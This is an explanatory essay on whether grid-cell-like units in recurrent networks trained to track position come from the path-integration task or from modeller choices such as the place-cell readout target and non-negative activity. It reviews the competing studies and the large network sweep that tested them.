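# Do interpretable representations in trained networks reflect the task or the modeller's choices?

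## The question, the grid cell and the networks trained to track position

In neural network research, a toy model is a small network that researchers train on one simple task so that they can examine its workings in full. Once it performs well, they look at what its units respond to. Sometimes the responses form a pattern that a person can interpret, such as a wave or a lattice. The researchers then often conclude that the task requires the pattern, and that other systems with the same task, from animal brains to much larger networks, are likely to contain it too.

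Whether the conclusion holds depends on where the pattern came from. It may come from the structure of the task, meaning what the required mapping from inputs to outputs forces on any network that solves it. It may also come from the statistics of the data. A network trained only on movement inside a square room may pick up the room's right angles, though tracking position does not depend on them. Or it may come from a modeller's choice, which is anything the researcher sets and the task does not dictate, including the form of the network's output, penalties on its activity, the training algorithm and the method of analysis. Researchers cannot tell these sources apart by studying one trained network, because all of them shaped it at once. They have to change one and hold the rest fixed. A pattern supports a claim about the task only to the extent that it persists when the data and the modeller's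 choices change.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside AI systems, make the same inference when they study a mechanism in a small network and expect to find it in a large language model. If the mechanism resulted from a setting the two networks do not share, researchers who look for it in the large model may miss what that model does instead.

The best-documented dispute over this inference is about whether networks trained to track their own position develop grid cells, the hexagonal code found in the mammalian brain. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) describes how neuroscientists extend the argument. If a network trained on some objective ends up with the responses that experimenters record in the brain, they infer that the brain is optimising that objective. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution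 when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, says that using a network to predict something unknown about the brain tests a hypothesis, but that reproducing a known result is less impressive because the network has so many parameters to adjust. The grid-cell results are the weaker kind of evidence, since every group that trained these networks already knew what grid cells look like.

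### Place cells, grid cells and modules

Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. A rat that starts from a known spot and senses its speed and heading can work out where it is even in the dark: its position is the starting point plus the sum of all the small displacements since. Two kinds of neuron dominate research on how mammals do this. Place cells, in the hippocampus, are active in one or a few places. Grid cells, which Edvard and May-Britt Moser and their students discovered in 2005, lie upstream in the medial entorhinal cortex. Each is active at many places, and the places form a hexagonal lattice, in which every point has six nearest neighbours at equal distances. (Some authors call the same lattice triangular, because its points are the corners of equilateral triangles.)

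Grid cells are grouped into modules. The cells in a module share a lattice spacing and orientation and differ only in how their lattices are shifted, so together they cover the whole floor. Spacings range from 20 or 30 cm to several metres, according to the review *Network mechanisms of grid cells*, and increase by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, a review of twenty years of theory, single out four properties for a full account to reproduce:

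- Single cells are active on hexagonal lattices.
- Each cell belongs to a module of shifted copies, which together cover every possible shift.
- One animal has several modules, each with its own lattice.
- Alongside the pure grid cells there are conjunctive cells, which are active on a lattice but only when the animal faces a particular direction.

Pure and conjunctive cells are less distinct than their names suggest. Gerlei, Passlack and colleagues (2020) found in *Grid cells are modulated by local head direction* that pure grid cells also carry information about direction, with a different set of preferred headings at each of a cell's active spots.

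There is good evidence that grid cells take part in path integration. In one of the experiments Dorrell and Whittington cite, researchers removed a type of receptor from the region in mice. This disrupted the grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and it impaired path integration.

Dorrell and Whittington also explain why shifted copies would suit position tracking. If every position had its own cell, updating would be simple, because the active cell and the step taken would determine the next cell, but the animal would need as many cells as there are positions. If each cell were instead active in several scattered places, each position would correspond to a combination of active cells, and N on-off cells allow up to 2^N combinations. The effect of a step north would then depend on the whole current combination, and the circuit would have to learn a separate rule for each one. A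 grid module needs only one rule for the whole room, because a step north passes the activity to the cell whose lattice lies one step further north, whichever lattice point the animal is on. However, positions exactly one lattice spacing apart produce the same activity in every cell of the module, so the brain needs other modules with different spacings to distinguish them.

In the leading circuit models, conjunctive cells pass activity from one pure grid cell to another. A pure grid cell excites a conjunctive cell with the same lattice. If that conjunctive cell's preferred direction is east, it excites the pure cell whose lattice lies a little further east. Connections that experimenters have estimated from spike timing fit this scheme.

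This is good reason to attribute the shifted copies to the task, but not the hexagonal pattern. A module of square lattices would pass activity along just as simply, and one model from before the discovery of grid cells used them.

### The standard experiment

Most of the network studies share one set-up, which Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, describe in enough detail to follow step by step. They simulate a square arena 2.2 m on a side and generate trajectories with a model of how rats move. The network receives the starting position and then, at each time step, only the animal's velocity, as one number for each axis. It is a recurrent network, meaning that its units feed back into one another, so that their activity at one step depends on their activity at the step before:

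r(t + 1) = σ[ J r(t) + M v(t) ]

Here r(t) lists the activities of the 4,096 hidden units at time t, and v(t) is the velocity. J holds the weights of the connections among hidden units, and M holds the weights from the velocity input to the hidden units. The function σ acts on each unit separately and is either tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, or a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and so rules out negative activity. The weights W turn the hidden activity into the output W r(t).

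Training requires a readout target, the encoding of position that the network's output has to match. It could be the x and y coordinates, or a distance and an angle. Sorscher and colleagues used the activities of 512 simulated place cells with centres scattered over the arena. The target is a modeller's choice because path integration does not require a particular encoding. An animal or a network that can produce any one of these has tracked its position. One could still count the target as part of the task, since it is literally part of the input-output mapping. Much of the later dispute concerns the choice of target.

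Backpropagation through time then adjusts J, M and W. The computer runs the network along a 20-step trajectory, measures how far the output is from the target at each step, and works backwards through the steps to find how a small change in each weight would alter the total error. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this for 10,000 batches of 200 trajectories.

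After training, the researchers freeze the weights and run the network along trajectories that cover the arena. They divide the floor into squares 2 cm wide and average each hidden unit's activity in each square. This gives a rate map for each unit, which they can compare with the rate map of a neuron in a live animal. A grid unit is a hidden unit whose rate map shows a hexagonal lattice. Researchers usually identify grid units with a grid score, which measures how well the map's autocorrelation (its match with shifted copies of itself) fits sixfold symmetry.

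Before training, the modeller sets hyperparameters such as the number of units, the learning rate and the width of the simulated place cells. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random initialisation and data order, and a sweep means training many networks while varying settings systematically. In a recent study, *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), ten networks that differed only in their seed developed 30.0 grid-like units on average, with a standard deviation of 19.2. The number of place-like units varied much less (299.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9). Every seed produced some units with periodic fields, so chance mainly affected how many there were. The study also swept three hyperparameters at ten values each, and place-like units appeared at nearly all of the thousand combinations.

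### The founding results and their wording

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, reported what was to their knowledge the first case of grid-like responses in a recurrent network trained to navigate. The network had 100 tanh units, received speed and heading as input, and was trained to output its x and y coordinates. Some units were active at points on a lattice, others along parallel stripes (band units) or along a wall, and most of the rest had stable but irregular maps.

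The lattices were roughly rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in hexagonal and triangular ones. This suggests that the statistics of the data influenced the lattice shape, since the network had to report the same two coordinates in every room, while the paths open to the animal differed. Cueva and Wei noted that this differs from real rats, whose lattices are usually hexagonal even in square boxes, and suggested that those rats had experienced rooms of other shapes. They thought a rat raised in a single square enclosure might develop a square lattice.

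The constraints also mattered, because lattices appeared only when the researchers added noise to the units, set the speed input to zero for much of the time, and penalised squared activity to represent metabolic energy use. The paper devotes a section to these constraints. Its abstract says only that grid cells and the other types "may be a natural solution for representing space efficiently" in a recurrent circuit, but its discussion calls the match with physiology strong evidence that the entorhinal cortex holds an efficient code for position. Cueva and Wei also listed features the network lacked, including the variety of lattice scales that divides the brain's grid cells into several modules.

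A larger study, *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, appeared in *Nature* the same year (2018). Banino, Barry and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, trained a recurrent layer of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which have internal gates that control what they retain. This layer fed a linear layer of 512 units, which fed the outputs. The outputs were trained to match the activity of simulated place cells, which had simple bumps of activity, and simulated head-direction cells. Dropout silenced a random half of the linear units at each training step.

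After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's position estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. The team counted 129 of the 512 linear units (25.2%) as grid-like, with spacings that clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, similar to the clustering expected from several grid-cell modules. The share was stable when they retrained the network 100 times, averaging 23% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. They then built the network into an agent that found goals in virtual mazes more often than a human expert did. Sorscher and colleagues later disputed the count and found the units no more grid-like than smoothed noise.

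Banino and colleagues report that no grid-like units emerged without regularisation such as dropout. Two sentences later, they write that such representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". "Generic" is accurate as a contrast with earlier navigation systems whose designers had put the grid cells in by hand. But a reader could also take it to mean that almost any network that path-integrates would develop grid-like units, which the dropout result contradicts.

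Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), asked why some networks produced square lattices and others hexagonal or irregular ones. They trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM network modelled on DeepMind's, and a one-layer network that takes place-cell activity as its input and has no movements to add up. All three gave the same results. Broad, bump-shaped place cells led to square lattices, and place cells with a central bump and an inhibitory ring around it led to amorphous patterns. When the researchers kept the ringed place cells and also forbade negative activity in the hidden units, regular hexagonal lattices appeared, which they explained with a theory of pattern formation. The one-layer result deserves more weight than it usually gets, because if hexagons arise in a network that does no path integration, finding them in a path integrator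 is weak evidence that path integration produced them.

The 2019 paper says that earlier models only "hint at" the hypothesis that grid patterns are an inevitable consequence of solving a navigation task. The abstract of a later preprint made a stronger claim, that hexagonal grids "arise generically" in biologically plausible networks trained to path integrate. In the version that *Neuron* published in 2023, that sentence omits "generically" and says that the grids arise "under simple biologically plausible constraints". The article's first highlight is "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells", which doesn't mention the readout target. A short summary on the same page does mention it, and describes centre-surround outputs as essential.

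In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) collected sentences like these and named the claim they saw in them the path integration hypothesis, which holds that learning to path integrate, possibly with activity constrained to be non-negative, generically and robustly causes networks to develop grid-like representations that match those in the brain. They reject it based on a sweep of more than 11,000 networks. Some of the papers come close to the hypothesis with phrases such as "generic network" and "arise generically", but others claimed much less, including that of Cueva and Wei, whose lattices depended on noise and a metabolic cost.

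## How the training target produces a grid pattern

Schaeffer and colleagues reject the path integration hypothesis, but something in training must still explain why some networks develop clean hexagonal maps. The most detailed explanation comes from Sorscher and colleagues, who defend the hypothesis. They published a theory alongside their networks in 2019 and set it out more fully in their 2023 article. The theory predicts a unit's map from two things the researcher sets, the shape of the readout target and whether activity may fall below zero, and does not take movement into account.

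In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs using non-negative principal component analysis* (2016), Yedidyah Dordek and colleagues trained a single-layer network on the activity of simulated place cells. The network learned by Oja's rule, which leads a unit to extract the first principal component of its inputs, the pattern that accounts for the most variation in them. The units developed square lattices, which became hexagonal when the researchers allowed only non-negative connections. Dorrell and Whittington credit this paper with the pivotal link in the argument, which is that place cells with an inhibitory surround vary most strongly at one spatial frequency, and that a ban on negative values turns that frequency into a hexagonal lattice. Sorscher and colleagues built on this result by arguing that a path-integrating network must solve the same problem at its output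 layer.

### From reconstruction error to a growing pattern

The theory leaves out time and velocity. It assumes that every hidden unit already has a stable activity at each position, and it asks which activity maps would best support the readout. Divide the arena into small squares. Let P be a table with one row per square and one column per simulated place cell, holding the target activities. Let G be the same kind of table for the hidden units, and W the readout weights. The network's output is then GW, and its error is the sum of the squared differences:

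E = ‖P − GW‖²

Two simplifications make this tractable. For any given G, ordinary least squares gives the best possible W, so one can assume that the readout is always at its best and study G alone. Many versions of G also do equally well, because W can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units. One may therefore choose a mixing that makes the maps orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and no two overlap. After these steps, minimising the error for a single map g amounts to maximising

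gᵀΣg, with gᵀg = 1, where Σ = PPᵀ / (number of place cells)

Σ is the correlation matrix of the targets. Its entry Σ(x, x′) is positive if the target activity at position x resembles the target activity at x′, and negative if place cells that are excited at one position are suppressed at the other. Gradient ascent changes the map according to

dg/dt = Σg − λg

where λ is a number that keeps the map's length at one. A unit's activity at x grows if the unit is active at positions with similar targets, and shrinks if it is active at positions with opposed ones. Equations of this type describe pattern formation, in which small random differences develop into regular stripes or spots.

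If all place cells have the same shape f and their centres cover the arena evenly, Σ(x, x′) depends only on the displacement between x and x′. The patterns that grow without changing form are then plane waves, which are sinusoidal stripes across the floor. Each plane wave has a wavevector that points at right angles to the stripes and has length k, equal to 2π divided by the distance between neighbouring crests.

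Averaging over evenly spread centres also makes Σ the autocorrelation of f, and the Fourier transform of an autocorrelation is the squared magnitude of the function's transform. Each wave therefore grows at the rate |f(k)|² − λ, where f(k) is the Fourier transform of the place-cell shape. Growth is exponential, so the wave with the most power in the target eventually outgrows the others, even if its lead is small, and the unit ends up with that wave's spatial frequency.

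If the place cells are circular, power depends on the wavevector's length, not its direction. The best wavevectors then form a ring, and every mixture of them reconstructs the target equally well. Two perpendicular waves make a square lattice, three waves at 60° can make a hexagonal one, and many waves together make an irregular map. This explains the amorphous maps that Sorscher and colleagues found when they used ringed place cells and allowed negative activity.

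Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the derivation assumes the hidden units have stable, orthonormal maps of the floor. The units of a recurrent network have to develop stable maps during training, and even then the maps are not orthonormal, since many units share nearly the same lattice. Sorscher and colleagues also used squared error in the derivation but trained their networks on a cross-entropy loss, although they reported similar results when they simulated the theory with that loss. They acknowledged in 2019 that the theory does not explain how networks learn to stabilise and update the patterns. The theory covers one sub-problem that a path integrator shares with any network that has the same output layer.

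Sorscher and colleagues nevertheless drew a strong connection to the hand-built circuit models of grid cells. In those models, neurons lie on a sheet, excite their neighbours and inhibit neurons further away, and bumps of activity form at regular intervals. The equation for that activity has almost the same form as the learning equation above, with the connection weights in place of Σ. They proved that the two equations settle into the same patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the pattern in the circuit models forms across a sheet of neurons, whose size is fixed in the brain, while the pattern in the learning theory forms across the floor of a room, and rooms differ in size and shape.

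### Difference of Gaussians and difference of softmaxes

Since the target's power spectrum decides the outcome, the exact shape of the simulated place cell matters a great deal. A difference of Gaussians (DoG) is a central bump minus a wider one:

f(x) = αE exp(−|x|²/2σE²) − αI exp(−|x|²/2σI²)

Here x is the displacement from the centre of the cell's field, αE and σE are the height and width of the bump, and αI and σI are those of the surround. (These widths have nothing to do with the activation function σ in the network equation.) In two dimensions the Fourier transform is

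f(k) ∝ αE σE² exp(−σE²k²/2) − αI σI² exp(−σI²k²/2)

and the correlation matrix has the spectrum |f(k)|². At k = 0 the "wave" is uniform activity over the whole floor. If the power peaks there, the theory predicts no lattice. A peak away from zero forms a ring of radius k*, where

k*² = [2 / (σI² − σE²)] · ln(αI σI⁴ / αE σE⁴)

Schaeffer and colleagues give the one-dimensional version of the transform, in which the widths are not squared. The argument has the same form, but the numbers differ.

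The following figures are illustrative calculations using σE = 12 cm and σI = 24 cm. Power is in units of σE⁴, with the height of the surround (or of the bump, in the Gaussian case) set to 1, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Target | Power at k = 0 | Ring radius | Power on the ring | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian, no surround | 1 | none | none | no lattice |
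| DoG, αE/αI = 1 | 9 | 11.3 rad/m | 0.089 | no lattice |
| DoG, αE/αI = 4 | 0 | 8.0 rad/m | 3.6 | lattice |

When the bump and the surround have equal heights, the surround outweighs the bump because it covers four times the area. The transform at k = 0 is proportional to 1 − 4 = −3, which gives a power of 9, about 100 times the power on the ring. Ignoring this uniform component would not make the ring dominant, because the longest wave that fits into a 2.2 m arena still has more than 50 times the ring's power.

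If the bump is four times as high as the surround, their volumes cancel. Power is then zero at k = 0, rises to a maximum at 8.0 rad/m and falls at higher k. A wave at this maximum has crests 0.78 m apart. In a hexagonal lattice made from three of these waves, neighbouring points are 2/√3 times as far apart as the crests, or about 0.91 m.

The published code arrives at the ratio of 4 through normalisation. It uses a difference of softmaxes (DoS), in which the bump and the surround are each divided by their sum over all place cells:

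p_i(x) = exp(−|x − c_i|²/2σE²) / S_E − exp(−|x − c_i|²/2σI²) / S_I

Here c_i is the centre of place cell i, S_E is the sum of the first exponential over all place cells, and S_I is the corresponding sum for the surround. With evenly spread centres, S_E and S_I are proportional to σE² and σI². Dividing each exponential by its sum therefore makes αE/αI equal to σI²/σE², which is 4 in this example. The target activities at any position then add up to 1 − 1 = 0, so the softmax removes the uniform component whatever widths the modeller picks.

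Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers from the Stanford group described a DoG with equal heights, while the code used the DoS. When they trained ReLU networks on the equal-height version, with settings that otherwise favoured grids, no grids appeared. The 2023 article does give the DoS formula. It calls the normalisation "slightly different" from that of a DoG and notes that this difference can move the ring. At the widths in the table, the normalisation also determines whether the ring or the uniform component has more power.

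A modeller who set the heights by hand could choose from a range of ratios. If the surround is twice as wide as the bump, most power falls on a usable ring for height ratios between roughly 2.8 and 13, by the same formulas. At the upper limit, one wavelength fills the arena. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that the feasible region spans less than one order of magnitude. Most of the networks they trained within that region still failed to develop lattices, so a suitable spectrum is necessary but not sufficient.

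The DoS target would be defensible if real place cells had responses of this shape, because it would then be a constraint that evolution faced and the resulting grids would be informative. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) compared the theory's two main assumptions about targets with recordings.

They tested for even coverage in 320 sessions of calcium imaging, which records many neurons at once through a fluorescent signal. For each session, they computed the place cells' correlation matrix and measured how far it was from one that depends only on displacement. The real matrices deviated significantly more than matrices from an idealised DoG population of the same size. This difference alone is weak evidence against even coverage, because no sample of real neurons would match a perfectly regular population.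 The stronger evidence is that the real matrices' leading eigenvectors, the patterns predicted to grow fastest, were not periodic in the sessions they display.

Recordings also do not support the inhibitory surround. Place cells' firing does not show one, but Sorscher and colleagues later suggested that the target might correspond to the input a place cell receives, below the threshold for firing. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore collected published voltage recordings from inside place cells and found no dip in voltage around the cells' firing fields. Another proposal is that the target represents only the grid cells' summed contribution to that input, but Schaeffer and colleagues know of no technique that could test this.

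Sorscher and colleagues describe the target as a way of exploring possible path integrators, not as a model of how grid cells develop. They add that any set of stable spatial responses with the same correlation structure would work as well as place cells. Dorrell and Whittington accept that the theory could be an interesting prediction about how place cells and grid cells are related, but they see no current evidence for that link. The surround therefore counts as a modeller's choice until such evidence appears.

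### Why a plain Gaussian gives no ring

Without a surround, αI is zero and the transform reduces to σE² exp(−σE²k²/2). This is largest at k = 0 and decreases as k increases, so a single unit should develop uniform activity.

Yet in 2019 Sorscher and colleagues obtained regular square lattices from broad Gaussian targets, which they attribute to the shape of the arena. Only certain waves fit into a square arena of side L, and their wavevectors lie on a square lattice with spacing 2π/L. Apart from uniform activity, the longest waves that fit run parallel to the walls, one in each direction. These waves also have the most power in a Gaussian target, and they sum to a square lattice. The square pattern therefore comes from the arena shape the modeller chose. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this a defect in a model of the brain, because the grid cells of real animals keep the same spacing across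 familiar rooms of different sizes. They also dispute that Gaussian targets produce lattices of any kind in the standard network.

### Why non-negative activity favours hexagons

A ring in the spectrum fixes the spacing but not the lattice type. To explain the hexagons, Sorscher and colleagues add a penalty on negative activity and expand it as a power series in g, up to third order. The constant term does not affect which map is best. The linear term only shifts the uniform background, and the quadratic term has the same effect as the limit on the map's length. The cubic term is the lowest-order term that distinguishes between mixtures of waves on the ring.

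The cubic term depends on the average of g³ over the floor. If g is a sum of waves, then g³ is a sum of products of three waves. Each product is itself a wave that averages to zero, unless its three wavevectors add up to zero, in which case it is constant. On the ring all wavevectors have the same length, and three vectors of equal length add up to zero only if they form the sides of an equilateral triangle. The cubic term therefore favours sets of three waves whose stripes cross at 60°, most strongly when their crests coincide. The points where the crests coincide form a hexagonal lattice. Two perpendicular waves of equal length contain no such triple, so the cubic term contributes nothing for a square lattice.

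The same result follows from comparing peaks with troughs. The hexagonal map, a sum of three cosines with coinciding crests, reaches 3 at the lattice points and never falls below −1.5. The square map, a sum of two perpendicular cosines, runs from −2 to 2. After scaling both maps to a root-mean-square activity of 1, the deepest trough is −1.2 for the hexagonal map and −2 for the square one. The hexagonal map therefore becomes non-negative with a smaller added constant, so less of its activity is uniform background. Dorrell and Whittington attribute an argument of this kind to Dordek and colleagues.

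The argument requires an asymmetry between positive and negative activity. Replacing g with −g leaves the quadratic terms unchanged but reverses the sign of the cubic one. Negating the input to tanh only negates its output, so tanh produces no cubic term. ReLU does produce one, as do many other functions. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a slightly shifted tanh, which still permits negative activity. Sorscher and colleagues justify non-negativity by the fact that neurons cannot fire at negative rates, but it is one of many choices that should favour hexagons.

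Results from the networks partly support this. In the 2023 article, ReLU networks had a higher average grid score than tanh networks at every strength of weight decay, a penalty on large connection weights. Penalising negative activity instead of banning it had the same effect. However, the score measures only sixfold symmetry, so it cannot show whether other lattices also became more common.

Schaeffer and colleagues also measured fourfold symmetry. They trained six networks on the DoS target at its most favourable settings, three with tanh and three with ReLU, and changed nothing else. Switching to ReLU raised the hexagonal scores, as the theory predicts, but it raised the square scores by more. The maps with high square scores looked like square lattices and occurred in the same networks as the hexagonal maps. Training ran 20 times as long as in the 2023 article, so incomplete training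 does not explain the square units. Six networks at one setting are a small sample, but the results contradict the claim by Sorscher and colleagues that non-negativity favours a single type of map.

This may be because the argument above concerns one unit and an infinitely thin ring. With many units, wavevectors of somewhat different lengths also contribute, and other triples can then sum to zero. Sorscher and colleagues examined some of these in 2019. For instance, the cubic term contributes at most 1.5 for a stripe pattern combined with a wave of twice its frequency, compared with 1.63 for an equilateral triangle.

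A right-angled triple of wavevectors, with two perpendicular ones of equal length and a diagonal one √2 times as long, would suit a square lattice. With equal amplitudes, its cubic term is as large as that of an equilateral triangle, so its only disadvantage is the loss of power away from the ring. That loss is small in the worked example, where waves of 6.7 and 9.5 rad/m, a factor of √2 apart, both have about 90% of the maximum power. This calculation is not a finding of either group, but it suggests that the theory allows square units more readily than its single-unit version implies.

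### How the target's width sets the spacing

According to the formula for k*, doubling both widths of the target halves the ring's radius and doubles the lattice spacing. For a DoS target with a surround twice as wide as the bump, the spacing is about 7.5 times σE. A bump 12 cm wide gives a spacing of 0.91 m, and the widths listed in the 2023 article, 20 and 40 cm, give about 1.5 m.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same dependence in trained networks. When they kept the DoS target and varied σE over a wide range, the grid spacing rose steadily with σE. Almost every network had a single cluster of spacings, so different spacings appeared only when they changed the target. They also treated the networks from this sweep as a stand-in for an animal with several modules and computed the ratios between neighbouring spacings. These were closer to 1 than to the brain's value of about 1.4. A match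 between such a network's grid spacing and an animal's is therefore no evidence that path integration determines that spacing, because a different target width would have produced a different spacing.

An earlier result shows that a model can match biology by accident. When Sorscher and colleagues simulated the theory for many units with a Gaussian target, the grid spacings formed several clusters, and some neighbouring clusters differed by a factor of about 1.4. This looked like the brain's series of grid modules, but they traced it to the shape of the simulated room. The five shortest wavevectors that fit into a square box have lengths in the ratio 1, √2, 2, √5 and 2√2, and the steps from 1 to √2 and from √2 to 2 are both a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Sorscher and colleagues report this and call the square, periodic environment an ad hoc modelling decision. If they had published only the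 factor of 1.4, readers could have taken it as strong support for the model.

### What is left for path integration to explain

As the theory would suggest, Sorscher and colleagues' one-layer network, which has no velocity input, formed hexagonal grids on the same targets. The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input, and in the 2023 article they computed its maps with standard matrix methods. For the version without constraints, they took the singular value decomposition of the target table P and kept nine maps. For the non-negative version, they ran an off-the-shelf routine for non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table by a product of two tables with no negative entries. This second method produced the hexagonal maps, so in this family of models they result from the target combined with the sign constraint.

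Neither group disputes this. Sorscher and colleagues wrote in the same article that the existence of grid cells does not imply path integration, and cited the model by Dordek and colleagues as a counterexample. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied to the criticism in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), where they maintain that hexagonal grids emerge robustly when the theory predicts them and fail to emerge when it does not. The theory's predictions come from the target's spectrum, so if the theory is right, training a network to path-integrate is not enough to produce grids.

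Path integration seems to explain why the lattices of grid units line up. Dorrell and Whittington observe that models without it produce two groups of hexagonal maps, one rotated about 30° relative to the other. Experimenters have not observed this in the brain, where the cells of a module share one orientation. When a recurrent network is trained to both path-integrate and match a DoG-like target, its grid units form a single aligned module.

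The 30° difference in orientation may come from the ring of waves. Three waves with adjustable phases allow at most six maps that do not overlap, so a network that needs more maps has to use other waves from the ring. A hexagonal lattice looks the same after a 60° rotation, so two lattices can differ in orientation by at most 30°. If the network only has to encode position, rotated lattices also help, because together they distinguish positions at which an aligned module has the same activity.

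A path integrator has a reason to give up that advantage. It must be able to compute the activity at the next position from the current activity and the movement alone. Dorrell and Whittington describe a mathematical version of this requirement, in which one fixed matrix per movement has to update the code correctly wherever the animal is:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for every position x

Here g(x) is the activity of all units at position x, and W(Δx) is the matrix for the movement Δx (not the readout weights used earlier). The requirement restricts the code to a small number of waves. Units that share the same few waves have lattices with the same orientation that differ only by a shift, as in a grid module.

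Grid lattices appear to align when a model has to path-integrate and to be rotated relative to each other when it does not. The comparison between a matrix factorisation and a recurrent network comes close to separating the task's effect from the modeller's choices, because the target stays similar while the task changes, although the two models also differ in other ways. Dorrell and Whittington report the same change in models that reward a code for preserving distances and use no place-cell target. Shared orientation is therefore a better candidate for a consequence of the task than the hexagonal pattern itself.

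## What thousands of trained networks showed, and the replies

The theory of the training target describes which maps would best support a given readout, but not whether or how often gradient descent finds those maps in a network that has to track its position. In the 2022 paper that started the dispute, Schaeffer and colleagues used code that earlier groups had published to train more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate, and checked how many developed grid units.

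### How the sweep worked

Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks with the standard set-up, using several encodings of position as the target. They used plain recurrent networks, LSTM networks and two simpler gated designs (GRU and UGRNN). They combined these with four activation functions (sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and linear) and three optimisers (SGD, Adam and RMSProp), the algorithms that turn error gradients into weight changes. They also varied the initial weights, dropout, the penalty on large weights and the random seed. For bump-shaped targets, they varied the width of the bump, the size of the surround, the relative heights of the two, and the number of places where each target cell was active.

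The loss function, which measures the error that training reduces, was squared error for Cartesian targets, a distance computed from the polar coordinates for polar targets, and cross-entropy for bump-shaped targets. A difference between Cartesian and DoS networks could therefore come partly from the loss. This problem doesn't arise when comparing Gaussian, DoG and DoS targets, because all three used cross-entropy.

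A network counted as tracking position if its average error was below 10 cm, less than 5% of the length of the arena's side. The test for grid cells was deliberately lenient, since a network counted as possibly having them if even one hidden unit's grid score exceeded a threshold.

There were too many combinations of settings to train them all, so the team concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. They argue that this bias favoured the earlier results and makes their own conclusion conservative. This argument is reasonable for the bump-shaped targets. But the overall share of networks with grid units also depends on how many runs the team gave each target. More DoS runs would have raised the share and more Cartesian runs would have lowered it, so it does not estimate how likely path integration is to produce grids, and the comparisons between settings are more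 informative.

### Results by readout target

Most networks tracked position to within 10 cm. In an online summary of the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of these successful networks had even possible grid units. Almost everything depended on the target:

| Readout target | Grid units |
| --- | --- |
| Cartesian coordinates | none |
| Polar coordinates | none |
| Gaussian bumps | none |
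| DoG, bump and surround of equal height | none |
| DoG, heights chosen to suit the theory | rare: 1 of 1,086 runs beat the DoS standard |
| DoS, one width and one field per cell | yes, at suitable widths |
| DoS, mixed widths and several fields per cell | none |

Some units in the Gaussian networks got high grid scores, but their maps had a rough triangular symmetry and no repeating pattern. The Cartesian result agrees with earlier work by Ingmar Kanitscheider and Ila Fiete. Their networks developed no grid units, even though they solved harder navigation problems, such as identifying which of several environments they were in.

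The Cartesian result seems to conflict with that of Cueva and Wei, whose networks output x and y coordinates and did form lattices. But they trained their networks with noise added to the units, an energy cost and long periods with the speed input at zero, none of which the sweep included. They found that the exact amount of noise and the exact method of setting the speed to zero were not crucial, so their lattices depended more on the kinds of constraint than on precise values. Their lattices were also roughly rectangular in square arenas, and a score for sixfold symmetry detects rectangular lattices poorly. The sweep shows that Cartesian targets are not enough to produce hexagonal grids, but Cartesian targets combined with noise and an energy cost could still produce lattices of some kind.

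### One run in 1,086

The DoG runs tested the theory most directly. Schaeffer and colleagues fixed the widths of the bump and the surround at values that worked well for DoS targets and varied their heights. The theory predicts lattices in all or most networks within a certain range of height ratios, and none outside it. No lattices appeared outside the range, as predicted, but most networks inside it had grid scores similar to or worse than those of smoothed random noise.

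The team then searched the range more densely and chose heights that closely matched those of the DoS target. Out of 1,086 runs, one had better grid scores than DoS networks trained at the best width. Its height ratio was about 3.57, close to the DoS target's ratio of 4. Two other runs with the same settings but different seeds scored poorly.

The other 1,085 runs may still have had some grid units, because beating the best DoS networks is a demanding standard. Three seeds are too few to show how often the successful setting works. The result is still a problem for the theory, because a DoG with these heights has nearly the same power spectrum as the DoS target. If the spectrum decided the outcome, the two should have performed about equally well, so something else in the target or the training must also matter. The number of grid-like units also varied widely between seeds in the more recent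 networks of *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, which were trained on a different objective.

Even the successful DoS networks almost always had a single grid module. The brain has several, so this is a substantial gap in the model. Vemund Schøyen and colleagues independently found the same single-module result, and both sides of the dispute accept it. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Sorscher and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that their own framework did not produce multiple modules.

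### Targets that vary as real place cells do

In the standard experiment, each simulated place cell has one field, and all the fields are the same size. Real place cells have fields of many sizes, often several per cell, and the fields are concentrated near borders, landmarks and places where the animal finds rewards. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether grids still appear when the training targets include some of this variety.

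They started from the DoS settings that were best for grids, which used plain or UGRNN networks with ReLU, a bump 12 cm wide and a surround twice as wide. They then gave each target cell one field plus a random number of extra ones, three on average. They drew bump widths between 6 cm and 1 m, with surrounds 1.25 to 4.5 times as wide. Networks trained on these targets tracked position as accurately as before, but none learned grid cells.

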